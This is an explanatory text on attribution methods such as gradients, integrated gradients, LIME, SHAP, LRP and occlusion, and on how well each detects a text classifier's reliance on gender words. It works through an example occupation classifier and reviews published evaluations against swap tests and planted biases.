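The word "she" has an input value of 1, so multiplying its gradient by that value leaves its score at 0.126. The product for "he" is zero because the word is absent, even though its gradient is −0.084. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this product equals the word's exact contribution to the output, which is why practitioners started from it.

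A neural network represents each token as an embedding of several hundred numbers, so the gradient gives several hundred scores per token. The program has to combine them into one, usually by taking their mean or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.4 and −0.3, the mean would be 0.05 and the L2 norm would be 0.5. The sign of the mean can show whether "she" counts for or against "nurse", but positive and negative scores cancel. The L2 norm avoids this cancelling but loses the sign. It may be enough for testing whether a classifier uses gender words at all, but the tester needs the sign to find out which gender the classifier favours for a job.

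### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The tester chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the program moves from the baseline to the real text in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

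Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. Like plain gradients, the method needs access to the model's internals, but it computes many gradients instead of one.

For the nurse classifier, the natural baseline is an empty text, which has a logit of −1.0 and a probability of 0.269. As the input values for the three words increase together from 0 to 1, the probability rises by 0.612 to 0.881. "She" accounts for 1.2 of the 3.0-point increase in the logit, so its attribution is 40% of the increase in probability, or 0.245.

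The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This makes it possible to check the arithmetic. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they advise using more steps if it is further off. With a single step, evaluated at the full text, the method reduces to input times gradient, and the three scores in the example add up to 0.315 instead of 0.612.

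The scores depend on the baseline. For text networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They also recommend choosing a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole prediction. In the nurse example, the model outputs 0.269 for the empty text, so the scores account only for the rise from that value.

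A tester interested in gender could choose the swapped text as the baseline. The "he" and "she" versions of the nurse text differ only in those pronouns, so "patient" and "graduated" score zero. Adding "she" scores 0.228 and removing "he" scores 0.152. Together they account for the full effect of the swap, 0.381.

When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the scores showed that the classifier treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A tester who only swapped words from a prepared list might never have tried that name.

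### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many copies of the text with random sets of words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple additive model *g* that predicts those outputs from the words still present, choosing the coefficients that minimise

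Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

In this formula, *z* is one of the shortened texts, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as *z* becomes less like the original. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution scores. LIME treats the classifier as a black box and can work from labels alone, although probabilities carry more information.

The width of the weighting function affects a word's coefficient. If all eight versions of the nurse text count equally, "she" gets a coefficient of 0.246. If the weights fall off so steeply that only the full text and the versions missing one word matter, the coefficient approaches 0.191, the occlusion score. The tester also limits the explanation to *K* words. With K = 1, LIME would list "patient" and omit "she", so a gender word's absence from a LIME explanation doesn't mean it has no influence.

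With long texts, LIME can try only a sample of the possible deletions, so two runs may produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists instability across repeated runs among LIME's documented drawbacks. A tester can run LIME several times to check whether the score of "she" stays about the same.

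Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and was right 94% of the time on new texts from the same collection. The prominent words in LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A gender word can similarly help an occupation classifier if it correlates with the label, even though it doesn't describe the job.

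SHAP also combines many deletions, but it takes its weights from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, divides the winnings of a team among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied it to the features of a prediction and proposed SHAP values as a common standard that several existing methods approximate. For a text of *d* words,

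φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where *S* runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are present.

The formula amounts to adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each word raises the probability. In the nurse text, "she" raises the probability by 0.281 when it comes first, 0.223 after "patient" alone, 0.291 after "graduated" alone, and 0.191 after both. It comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second once after each of the other words, so its average is 0.243. SHAP scores are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients, so the three words' scores add up to the full 0.612.

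Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of the words. The nurse text has eight subsets, but a 72-word biography has 2^72, or almost five sextillion. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples subsets and fits an additive model to the outputs, as LIME does, but it weights the subsets so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs.

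Before using SHAP to test for gender words, the tester must decide what counts as a word being absent. One option is to delete the word or fill the gap with replacement values, regardless of the rest of the text. Another is to average the classifier's outputs over realistic texts that contain the remaining words. With the second option, "she" can receive a nonzero score even if its weight in the classifier is zero. Biographies that contain "she" may mention patients more often, so knowing that "she" is present raises the expected output through "patient". Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which option is better in general. For anti-classification, the first option seems clearly better because only it holds the rest of the text fixed.

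### Scores from inside the network

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, updates its numbers for each token using information from the other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. For each token, the weights are positive and add up to one. A tester with access to the network's internals can read them without further calculation and treat a large weight on "she" as a high score. The nurse classifier has no attention mechanism, so this method gives no scores for it.

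An attention weight measures how much one layer draws on a token, not how much the token affects the prediction. It has no sign, so it can't show whether "she" counted for or against "nurse". Information also reaches the output by other routes, so Sundararajan and colleagues consider attention an incomplete picture. Attention rollout addresses part of the problem by multiplying the weights of successive layers to trace how information from each input token spreads through the network. Balkır and colleagues describe a heated debate over whether attention explains predictions at all. Sceptics have found that very different attention weights can lead to almost the same output. Defenders reply that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one.

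Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the words. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit *j* in the upper layer and z_ij is the contribution of unit *i* to it, its value times the connecting weight. The total stays the same at every layer. In the nurse example there is only one layer, and the logit of 2.0 splits in the ratio 1.2 : 1.5 : 0.3. "She" receives 0.8, "patient" 1.0 and "graduated" 0.2. The score of 0.8 is lower than the weight of 1.2 because the rule spreads the constant −1.0 over the words.

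LRP needs full access to the network and a suitable rule for each kind of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. This is a drawback in a test for anti-classification bias, because two such classifiers either both have the bias or both lack it.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, used a version of LRP for transformers on biographies from five medical professions. They trained a language model called RoBERTa on a deliberately distorted dataset in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The resulting classifier identified no male nurses correctly. "She", "mrs." and "her" had high positive scores for "nurse" in women's biographies, and "he" had a negative score in men's.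 The signs were reversed for "surgeon". In this extreme case, the scores matched the known bias in the training data, and their signs showed its direction.

### Why the same word gets different numbers

The four methods below explain the probability of "nurse" for the same text. Each method's scores add up to the full rise of 0.612, except those of occlusion and input times gradient.

| Method | "she" | "patient" | "graduated" | Sum |
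|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.126 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.315 |
| Occlusion | 0.191 | 0.258 | 0.035 | 0.484 |
| SHAP | 0.243 | 0.313 | 0.056 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 0.245 | 0.306 | 0.061 | 0.612 |

The swap from "she" to "he" changes the probability by 0.381, more than any of the scores for "she".

Most of the variation in the "she" column comes from the bend in the logistic curve. When applied to the logit instead of the probability, all four methods give "she" exactly 1.2. When applied to the probability, each method in effect multiplies 1.2 by a slope of the curve, but each measures that slope over a different stretch. The gradient uses the slope at the text itself, where the logit is 2.0 and the slope is 0.105. Occlusion uses the average slope between logits of 0.8 and 2.0, which is 0.159. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between logits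 of −1.0 and 2.0, which is 0.204.

Even in logits, the swap changes the output by 2.0 rather than 1.2, so the bend doesn't explain the swap's result. The additional 0.8 comes from the weight of "he", which is not in the text. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients with an empty baseline all compare "she" with no word, while the swap compares it with "he".

If "he" had the same weight as "she", 1.2, swapping the two words would have no effect, because the classifier would respond to the presence of a pronoun and not to its gender. The attribution scores for "she" would nevertheless stay the same. If instead "she" had a weight of zero and "he" a weight of −2.0, "she" would score zero with every method in the table, yet replacing it with "he" would lower the probability from 0.69 to 0.23. A high score for a gender word therefore doesn't prove anti-classification bias, and a score of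 zero doesn't rule it out. The tester can avoid both errors by also scoring the swapped text or by using it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that when two methods use different baselines or different ways of removing a word, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not necessarily anything about the model. Disagreement is common. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores also report the choices behind them.

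### Turning scores into a test

Highlighted words in a single biography are an illustration, and researchers on fairness in language processing long used them mainly that way. In a 2022 review, Balkır and colleagues found only a handful of papers that applied explanation methods to social bias. All of them used attribution, and all but one used it to demonstrate a point on a few examples. Testing a classifier requires a number for each text and a rule for combining those numbers over many texts.

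A tokenizer may split a name like "Laquinta" into two or three tokens with separate scores. If a method's scores add up to the total, summing the scores of the pieces gives a score for the name and leaves the total unchanged. For occlusion, it is better to delete the whole name at once. Repeated pronouns should also be deleted together. The nurse classifier records only whether a word occurs, so deleting one of two occurrences of "she" does not change its output.

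The tester should also fix the list of gender words before looking at any scores. Someone who adds "husband" to the list after seeing that it scores highly will find more reliance than someone who started with names, pronouns and titles. Both lists are defensible, but they test for reliance on different kinds of words.

One common summary is a top-k rate, the share of texts in which a gender word is among the *k* words with the largest scores, ignoring their signs:

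top-k rate = (1/N) Σ 1[a gender word is among the top k words of x_i]

The nurse text counts as a hit for k = 2 but not for k = 1, because every method in the table ranks "patient" above "she". With k = 1, the test would miss a gender word even though replacing it lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50.

A large *k* causes the opposite problem. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether two training techniques that keep predictions stable when words are replaced by near-synonyms also make classifiers depend less on gender. It used LIME to count the gender tokens among the top 5 words of toxic-comment predictions and the top 50 words of occupation predictions. In 500 biographies, the count fell from 626 to 500 with one technique and to 429 with the other.

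But the median biography in this dataset is only 72 tokens long, so a list of 50 words covers most of the text and can include words with little influence. The sample also favoured the new techniques, because Pruksachatkun and colleagues drew it from texts that the ordinary classifier got wrong and the retrained one got right. The fall in the counts shows that gender tokens moved down the ranking in those texts, but not how often gender words influenced predictions in general.

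The other common summary uses the size of the scores instead of their rank. Wang and colleagues define sensitive token reliance as the score with the largest absolute value among the sensitive tokens in a text:

reliance(x, c) = a_j*, where j* is the sensitive token with the largest |a_j|

Here *c* is the class whose prediction the scores explain. If "she" scores 0.19 and "her" scores −0.05, the result is 0.19. Adding or averaging the scores of several sensitive tokens gave similar results. Using the raw scores worked better than rescaling them within each text.

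Unlike a rank, this number doesn't depend on the other words' scores, but its meaning varies by method. An occlusion score of 0.19 is a drop of 19 percentage points, while the L2 norm of a gradient has no such direct meaning and is useful mainly for comparing texts within one model. The name is also slightly misleading, because the number is a score the method assigns, not the result of a swap.

Interpreto, a free Python library that Poché, Mullor and colleagues presented in December 2025, offers ten attribution methods for language models, including occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. Older libraries such as Captum and SHAP cover many of the same methods. By default, Interpreto merges word pieces into whole words and explains logits instead of probabilities. Poché and colleagues chose logits because the softmax function makes each class's probability depend on all the other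 classes.

Computing scores from logits affects what they mean for reliance. If "she" adds the same amount to the logits of all 28 occupations, it gets a high score for each of them but changes no probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME's simple additive model fits logits more naturally, but its coefficients are then further removed from the classifier's actual decision. To test whether gender words alter predicted probabilities, a tester should switch the software to probabilities, or at least compare the scores across classes.

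Attribution is also harder to use on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues left these models out of their experiments because most of the attribution went to the model's own intermediate steps, not to the input text. If "she" influenced those steps, its effect on the answer would be hidden.

### Weighting gradients by gender information

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, proposed a measure that can include gender proxies as well as gender words. Their accumulated prediction sensitivity combines two quantities for every word, namely how strongly the classifier responds to it and how much information about gender it carries:

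P = wᵀJv

*J* is a table of absolute gradients, with one row for each class and one column for each input number. The list *w* sets how much each class counts, and the team gave all classes equal weight. The list *v* gives how much each input number counts as gender information. Neither list contains negative numbers, and each adds up to one.

In the simplest version, *v* gives equal weight to the words on a fixed list and zero to all others. For the nurse text only "she" is on the list, so P equals its gradient, 0.126. In the more ambitious version, the team trained a second classifier to predict the person's gender from the same texts and used its gradients as the weights. Suppose this gender classifier gave "she" a weight of 0.7, "patient" 0.2 and "graduated" 0.1. Then

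P = 0.7 × 0.126 + 0.2 × 0.157 + 0.1 × 0.031 = 0.123

The result is almost the same, but about a quarter of it now comes from "patient". Krishna and colleagues found that their gender classifiers responded mostly to words such as "she", "her" and "woman", but also to "social" and "architecture". With these weights, the measure would stay above zero for a classifier that ignored every gender word and used only proxies, so it tests something broader than anti-classification.

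With a fixed list, P comes closer to the anti-classification rule. Krishna and colleagues prove that P is zero whenever changing the protected features never changes the output. They call this condition statistical parity, which usually means equal rates of positive decisions across groups, but their formula is the anti-classification condition. The converse doesn't hold, because P can be zero for a text where the gradient is flat even though a full swap would change the prediction.

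Krishna and colleagues then compared the measure with human judgements. They used 900 biographies that an occupation classifier had misclassified and 900 comments that a toxicity classifier had misclassified. At least three crowd workers saw each text with its predicted label and judged whether the prediction seemed biased. The workers agreed moderately well (a Fleiss kappa of 0.43 for the biographies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team calculated how strongly the majority judgement correlated with each measure.

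| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients with equal weight on every word | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Swap test | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Gradients weighted by a word list | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Gradients weighted by a gender classifier | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the word embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The best version of the measure agreed with people's judgments noticeably better than the swap test did. Most of the advantage came from the gender classifier and the embeddings, since the measure barely improved on the swap test when it used a plain word list. Even the best correlation was modest, partly because the workers often disagreed with each other.

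These figures don't show that prediction sensitivity is the better test of reliance on gender words. The workers saw a biography and a wrong label, but couldn't know what the classifier would have predicted with other pronouns. One example in their instructions was Mary, a data analyst with 25 years of experience whom the classifier labels a nurse. That error fits a stereotype, and would even if the classifier had ignored the name "Mary" and misread some other phrase. A measure may match such judgements more closely because it also responds to stereotyped proxies.

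## Do attribution scores find gender-word reliance?

An attribution method scores every word of any text, whether or not the scores reflect what the classifier computed. To judge the scores, a tester needs separate evidence of whether the classifier relies on gender words. Some researchers have planted a gender bias in the training data and looked for it in the scores. Others have written sentences in which only the gender words indicate the right answer, or have compared the scores with swap test results. Many studies rely on the scores without such evidence.

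### Scores without a check

Pruksachatkun and colleagues used LIME to count gender words in toxic comments as well as in biographies. After robustness training, the count among the top five words fell from 37 to 23 in a convolutional network, a type of neural network that processes short runs of neighbouring words, and from 69 to 37 in BERT.

The near-synonyms for "girl" in this training included "girls" and "women" but not "boy", so the classifiers were not directly trained to ignore the difference between male and female words. Even so, a combined measure of the differences in true and false positive rates between identity groups fell from 0.508 to 0.184 in the convolutional network and from 0.553 to 0.286 in BERT.

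The lower counts and smaller gaps are consistent with less use of gender words, but they don't establish it. "She" can drop out of the top five just because an insult now scores higher, and the gaps in error rates can shrink for other reasons. When the team added explicit swaps such as "he" for "she" to the training, which should have made the classifiers less sensitive to gender words, the combined measure was worse than with synonyms alone, at 0.237 and 0.347. The team suspects this was because the added pairs covered only male and female words, while the measure also covered non-binary people and sexual orientations.

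For some tasks, a high score for a gendered word is not a sign of bias, because a good classifier needs that word. A sexism detector, for example, has to take account of "women" to distinguish the sexist remark "women can't drive" from "learners can't drive", which is not sexist. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fahim Muntasir and Jannatun Noor (2025), who applied LIME to a sexism detector, found gendered words among its key features, and treated this as evidence of gender bias. But the score alone is not enough to tell whether the detector uses these words legitimately or flags any comment that mentions women.

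Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, tested attribution methods against human annotations. They trained BERT to recognise statements that express a gender stereotype, and three crowd workers highlighted the words that made each statement seem stereotypical. Agreement is the number of words that both the method and the workers chose, divided by the number that either chose. On words that at least two workers chose, agreement was 32.4% for LIME, 36.5% for integrated gradients, 37.6% for SHAP and 37.9% for attention. On words that all three chose, it ranged from 11.7% for SHAP to 26.2% for integrated gradients.

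More than 95% of the words that the methods picked out were not explicitly gendered, and pronouns such as "he" and "she" rarely appeared. Jeyaraj and Delany had discarded the scores of stopwords, the very common words that language software often filters out, and standard stopword lists include these pronouns. The pronouns may therefore be rare because of this filter rather than because the classifier ignores them.

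Even perfect agreement with the annotators would show only that the attribution scores look plausible to people. The annotators marked the words they thought made a statement stereotypical, but a classifier can reach the same answer from words that people wouldn't mark.

### Planting a bias in the training data

Brandl and colleagues distorted a set of biographies so that every nurse was a woman and every surgeon was a man, which lets researchers check attribution scores against a known bias. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordinary classifier's F1 score was 0 on male nurses and 14.8 on female surgeons.

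Brandl and colleagues then neutralised the biographies in the training and test data. They replaced pronouns with "they" and "them", titles with "Mx", and personal names with a placeholder such as "Joe Doe". The F1 score rose to 61.5 for male nurses and 69.1 for female surgeons. With three other debiasing techniques, which left the gender words in the text, the score for male nurses was still 0. These results are strong evidence that the gender words caused most of the failures.

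The attribution scores described in the previous section were consistent with this. In women's biographies, "mrs." (0.4) and "she" (0.3) counted towards "nurse" about as much as "nurses" (0.4) and "nursing" (0.3) did.

The bias was visible in only some of the explanations. In men's biographies, the five words that counted most towards "surgeon" were "surgeon", "surgery", "surgical", "surgeons" and "neurosurgery". An auditor who read only these would think the classifier was sensible, even though it missed nearly all the female surgeons. The bias was visible in women's biographies, where "she" counted against "surgeon" with a score of −0.3. Testers therefore need to look at people whose gender is rare in the occupation, and at negative scores as well as positive ones.

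The size of a score also poorly indicated how severe the problem was. With spectral decoupling, a debiasing technique that discourages the classifier from producing large logits, the score of "she" for "nurse" fell from 0.3 to 0.1 and that of "he" rose from −0.3 to −0.1, but the classifier still recognised no male nurses. The software had also rescaled these scores within each text, which makes it even harder to compare classifiers.

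A planted bias this extreme is easy to detect. The experiment shows that attribution can find it, but not how small a bias attribution would miss, or how often gender words score highly in a classifier that doesn't rely on them. The neutralised classifier can't be used to measure that false-positive rate because its texts contained no gender words to score. Brandl and colleagues also trained classifiers on gender-balanced biographies with the gender words left in, but published word lists only for the distorted data.

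### Sentences that differ only in their gender words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which gender words are the only evidence for the correct label. They collected 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle" and "They touch the heart of their parent's sibling". The classifier has to identify which version a sentence is. The altered words include nouns such as "aunt" and "king", so the list is wider than names, pronouns and titles.

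In a second dataset, only the words that refer to the sentence's subject change, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt". This is harder because a gendered word may refer to someone other than the subject.

Apart from grammatical adjustments, the versions of each sentence differ only in the altered words, so a classifier that tells them apart must respond to those words. Most of the BERT models that the team trained on the first dataset were right more than 99% of the time, so they certainly rely on the altered words. The remaining question is whether the attribution scores identify those words.

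Wilming and colleagues measured this with mass accuracy. They rescale a sentence's scores so that each is between 0 and 1 and all of them add up to 1, and then sum the scores of the altered words:

MA = Σ_j s_j · h_j

Here s_j is the rescaled score of word *j*, and h_j is 1 if the team altered that word and 0 otherwise. The measure equals 1 when the method assigns the whole score to altered words.

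Mass accuracy was well short of 1. For most methods, it stayed below 0.25 on the dataset with altered subjects but was often above 0.25 on the dataset with all gendered words altered. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT models, and LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP also did comparatively well. The methods did not always agree on a single sentence, and input times gradient also varied between models. In one example, it gave a high score to "she" in one version of BERT but favoured the name "Bella" in another.

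A gender word can be easy to spot even when mass accuracy is low. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, two of them altered, and the mass accuracy is 0.25. The altered words could each score 0.125 while the others average 0.042. Both would then probably rank highest, and a top-k test would find them, even though three quarters of the total attribution went to the other words.

The benchmark also treats any score on an unaltered word as an error, but such a score can be correct. BERT was pretrained on large collections of ordinary text and may have learned to associate "kitchen" with women. If "kitchen" still pushes its output towards "female" in all three versions, a positive score for "kitchen" correctly describes the classifier. Wilming and colleagues recognise this possibility. When they retrained BERT's embeddings on their balanced sentences, mass accuracy rose, and they conclude that the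 original embeddings carried gender associations that affected the scores. In a small network trained only on these sentences, mass accuracy was much higher for almost every method.

The strongest baseline scores each word by its covariance with the label in the data, without using the classifier, yet no attribution method beat it. Mass accuracy therefore measures how well scores match the data. It is evidence of reliance only because a classifier has to use gender words to be accurate on this dataset, whereas in a real occupation task it can be accurate without them.

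### Different scores for "he" and "she"

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025) used the same sentences to test whether explanations are equally good for both genders. They applied six attribution methods to five language models and evaluated the scores with seven measures. Four measure faithfulness, including comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring words are removed. The others measure how strongly the scores concentrate on a few words and how much they change when the input changes slightly.

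Besides the two GECOBench datasets, the team used 1,675 sentence pairs about stereotypes, written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and short texts made from COMPAS criminal records. They tested 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run. The quality of the attribution scores differed significantly between male and female texts in 72.4% of the combinations, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations.

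To rule out bias from earlier training, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the balanced sentences. More than 80% of these runs still showed a significant difference, so the researchers conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

That conclusion is doubtful, because balanced data can produce a lopsided classifier. Consider one that has to tell "she" sentences from "he" sentences and computes the logit for "female" as

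z = −2 + 4·she

A classifier that checks only for "she" gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 on both "she" and "he" sentences, so it is equally accurate on both. Deleting "she" lowers that probability to 0.12, but deleting "he" changes nothing, because the classifier treats every sentence without "she" as male. Occlusion therefore gives "she" a score of 0.76 and "he" a score of zero. Both scores are right, but comprehensiveness would rate the explanations of female sentences far higher than those of male sentences.

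One observation by Dhaini and colleagues supports this reading. For a given model, the same gender often had the better result on the faithfulness measures across attribution methods. They take this to mean that which gender does better depends more on the model than on the method.

### Comparing scores with swap results

The most direct check is whether the texts with high attribution scores for gendered words are also the texts whose predictions change in a swap test. Wang and colleagues did this on a larger scale than anyone before them, using comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw collections that mention a gender, a race or a religion. They left out comments with slurs because slurs are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

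The team used five models. They trained two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, on the task. Both are encoders, which read a whole text at once. The other three are small chat models, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen, which the team only prompted. These are decoders, which generate text token by token.

The comparison covered 16 attribution variants. Several methods had two variants, one using the mean and the other the L2 norm. Occlusion also had two, one with the sign and one without. The rest included KernelSHAP, three ways of using attention, and DeepLift, which measures contributions against a baseline text.

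For each comment, Wang and colleagues compared sensitive token reliance, the largest score among the listed terms, with individual unfairness, their swap measure. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. A correlation near 1 would mean that comments with higher scores also tend to have larger swap effects.

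They printed exact correlations only for race. These are the figures for the ordinary BERT classifier and for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | BERT, race | Qwen3-4B, race |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
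| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for gender and religion. Occlusion worked best on BERT, and gradient methods with an L2 norm worked best on Qwen3-4B. For the best methods, the correlations were usually statistically significant in every combination of group and label, or in all but one. Taking the mean instead of the L2 norm made the results considerably worse. The team attributes this to the mean having to capture the direction of a word's influence correctly, which the L2 norm does not. Individual unfairness has no direction either, so dropping the sign does not hurt the L2 norm in this comparison.

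KernelSHAP's weak result may come from its settings. It took 0.138 seconds per comment on BERT, less than half of occlusion's 0.330 seconds, so it probably used only a small sample of the possible deletions.

The success of occlusion is less surprising, because it has a mathematical link to the swap test. Let f(she) be the output for a text, f(he) the output for its swapped version, and f(∅) the output after deleting all the gender words. Both versions leave the same remainder, so

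|f(she) − f(he)| ≤ |f(she) − f(∅)| + |f(he) − f(∅)|

If deleting the gender words changes the output for neither the original text nor the swapped text, swapping them can't change the output either. In the nurse example from the previous section, deleting "she" lowers the probability by 0.191 and deleting "he" from the swapped text raises it by 0.190, which add up to the swap's full effect of 0.381. Wang and colleagues scored only the original comment, one word at a time, so scores of zero would not guarantee that a swap has no effect, but the scores do measure something close to half of the swap's effect.

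### Gender results and the limits of a correlation

Wang and colleagues repeated their gender analysis using scores for only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", instead of their full list of 222 terms for each gender. The swaps still used the full list. The correlations hardly changed, so a tester may be able to find the affected comments from the pronoun scores alone, at least where pronouns are common.

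They also tried a different task, in which one Llama and one Qwen model classified the sentiment of 1,000 Twitter posts about men and women. Occlusion and the L2-based methods again gave high correlations.

Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would match swap effects best. On race comments with BERT, DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers of an encoder, had the highest comprehensiveness, but its correlation with swap effects was only 0.40. Occlusion with the sign ignored had one of the lowest comprehensiveness values and the highest correlation, 0.66. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measures consider every word in the text and mask words instead of swapping them. A method can therefore describe a prediction well overall but poorly indicate how the prediction changes when one group replaces another.

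A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in swap effects unexplained, and a correlation of 0.32 leaves about 90% unexplained. Testers also can't use a correlation to decide how high the score of "she" must be before the classifier counts as biased, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

Some of the correlation may also reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than its use of gender words. Removing "patient" from the nurse text lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.62 and makes the classifier easier to sway. The gradient score of "she" rises from 0.126 to 0.282, and the effect of a swap rises from 0.381 to 0.440. But the score of "graduated", a neutral word, also rises, from 0.031 to 0.071, so in these two texts it follows the swap effect just as the score of "she" does. Correlating swap effects with the scores of neutral words would show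 how much of the link reflects uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a control.

The lowest correlations occurred mainly in models with small swap effects, such as those trained on swapped copies of the comments. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because these models make few biased predictions. But it means the scores are least informative for a developer who has removed most of the bias and wants to find the rest.

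### Choosing the fairest of several models

A company that has trained several classifiers may want to know which one relies least on gender. Wang and colleagues tested whether average attribution scores could identify it. They compared seven versions of each encoder, the ordinary one and six debiased ones, and four versions of each decoder with different prompts. They ranked the versions by the average absolute score of the sensitive words over a validation set, which had 500 comments for gender. They then checked whether this ranking matched the ranking by average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

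The seven BERT versions had average gender swap effects of 0.42 to 0.98 percentage points on Civil Comments. Qwen3-4B's effect was 2.41 points with a plain prompt, 3.34 when the prompt included examples, 3.16 when it asked the model to imagine a world without gender bias, and 1.83 when it told the model not to rely on stereotypes.

No attribution method ranked the models reliably. Some did well in particular cases, such as occlusion for gender in Qwen3-4B, but none consistently matched the obvious alternative, running the swap test on the validation comments. For the decoders, that test ranked all four versions correctly. A random guess would rank four versions correctly about once in 24 attempts, so a single good ranking is weak evidence for an attribution method.

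Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing changes how a model's scores behave, which makes them hard to compare across models. For example, multiplying all the nurse classifier's weights and its constant by five raises the logit of the "she" text from 2 to 10, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so the gradient score of "she" falls from 0.126 to 0.0003. The "he" text still has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.50, so the effect of the swap grows from 0.381 to 0.500. The scaled classifier therefore looks almost free of gender reliance by its gradient score, although it relies on gender more than the original.

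The team also tried to predict differences in accuracy and error rates between groups. Neither the attribution scores nor the same differences measured on the validation comments predicted them better than chance. With validation sets of this size, noisy error rates may explain the failure as much as weaknesses in the attribution scores do.

### Training with a penalty on the scores

If high scores for gendered words signal a problem, a developer can train the classifier to keep them low. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

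L = L_task + α · L_debias

L_task measures the errors on the task, L_debias is the average size of the sensitive words' scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The team left out KernelSHAP, DeepLift and DecompX because the scoring method must make it possible to calculate how the scores change as the model's weights change. For occlusion, they penalised the difference between the model's output for a comment and its output for the same comment with all the sensitive words masked.

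They tried several values of α and chose among them by balancing accuracy against a fairness measure on validation comments. For gender, the penalties considerably reduced the differences between groups in accuracy and in the share of toxic comments missed, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. One gradient penalty also raised accuracy and lowered the swap effect. Penalising only pronoun scores worked slightly less well than using the full list but preserved accuracy better.

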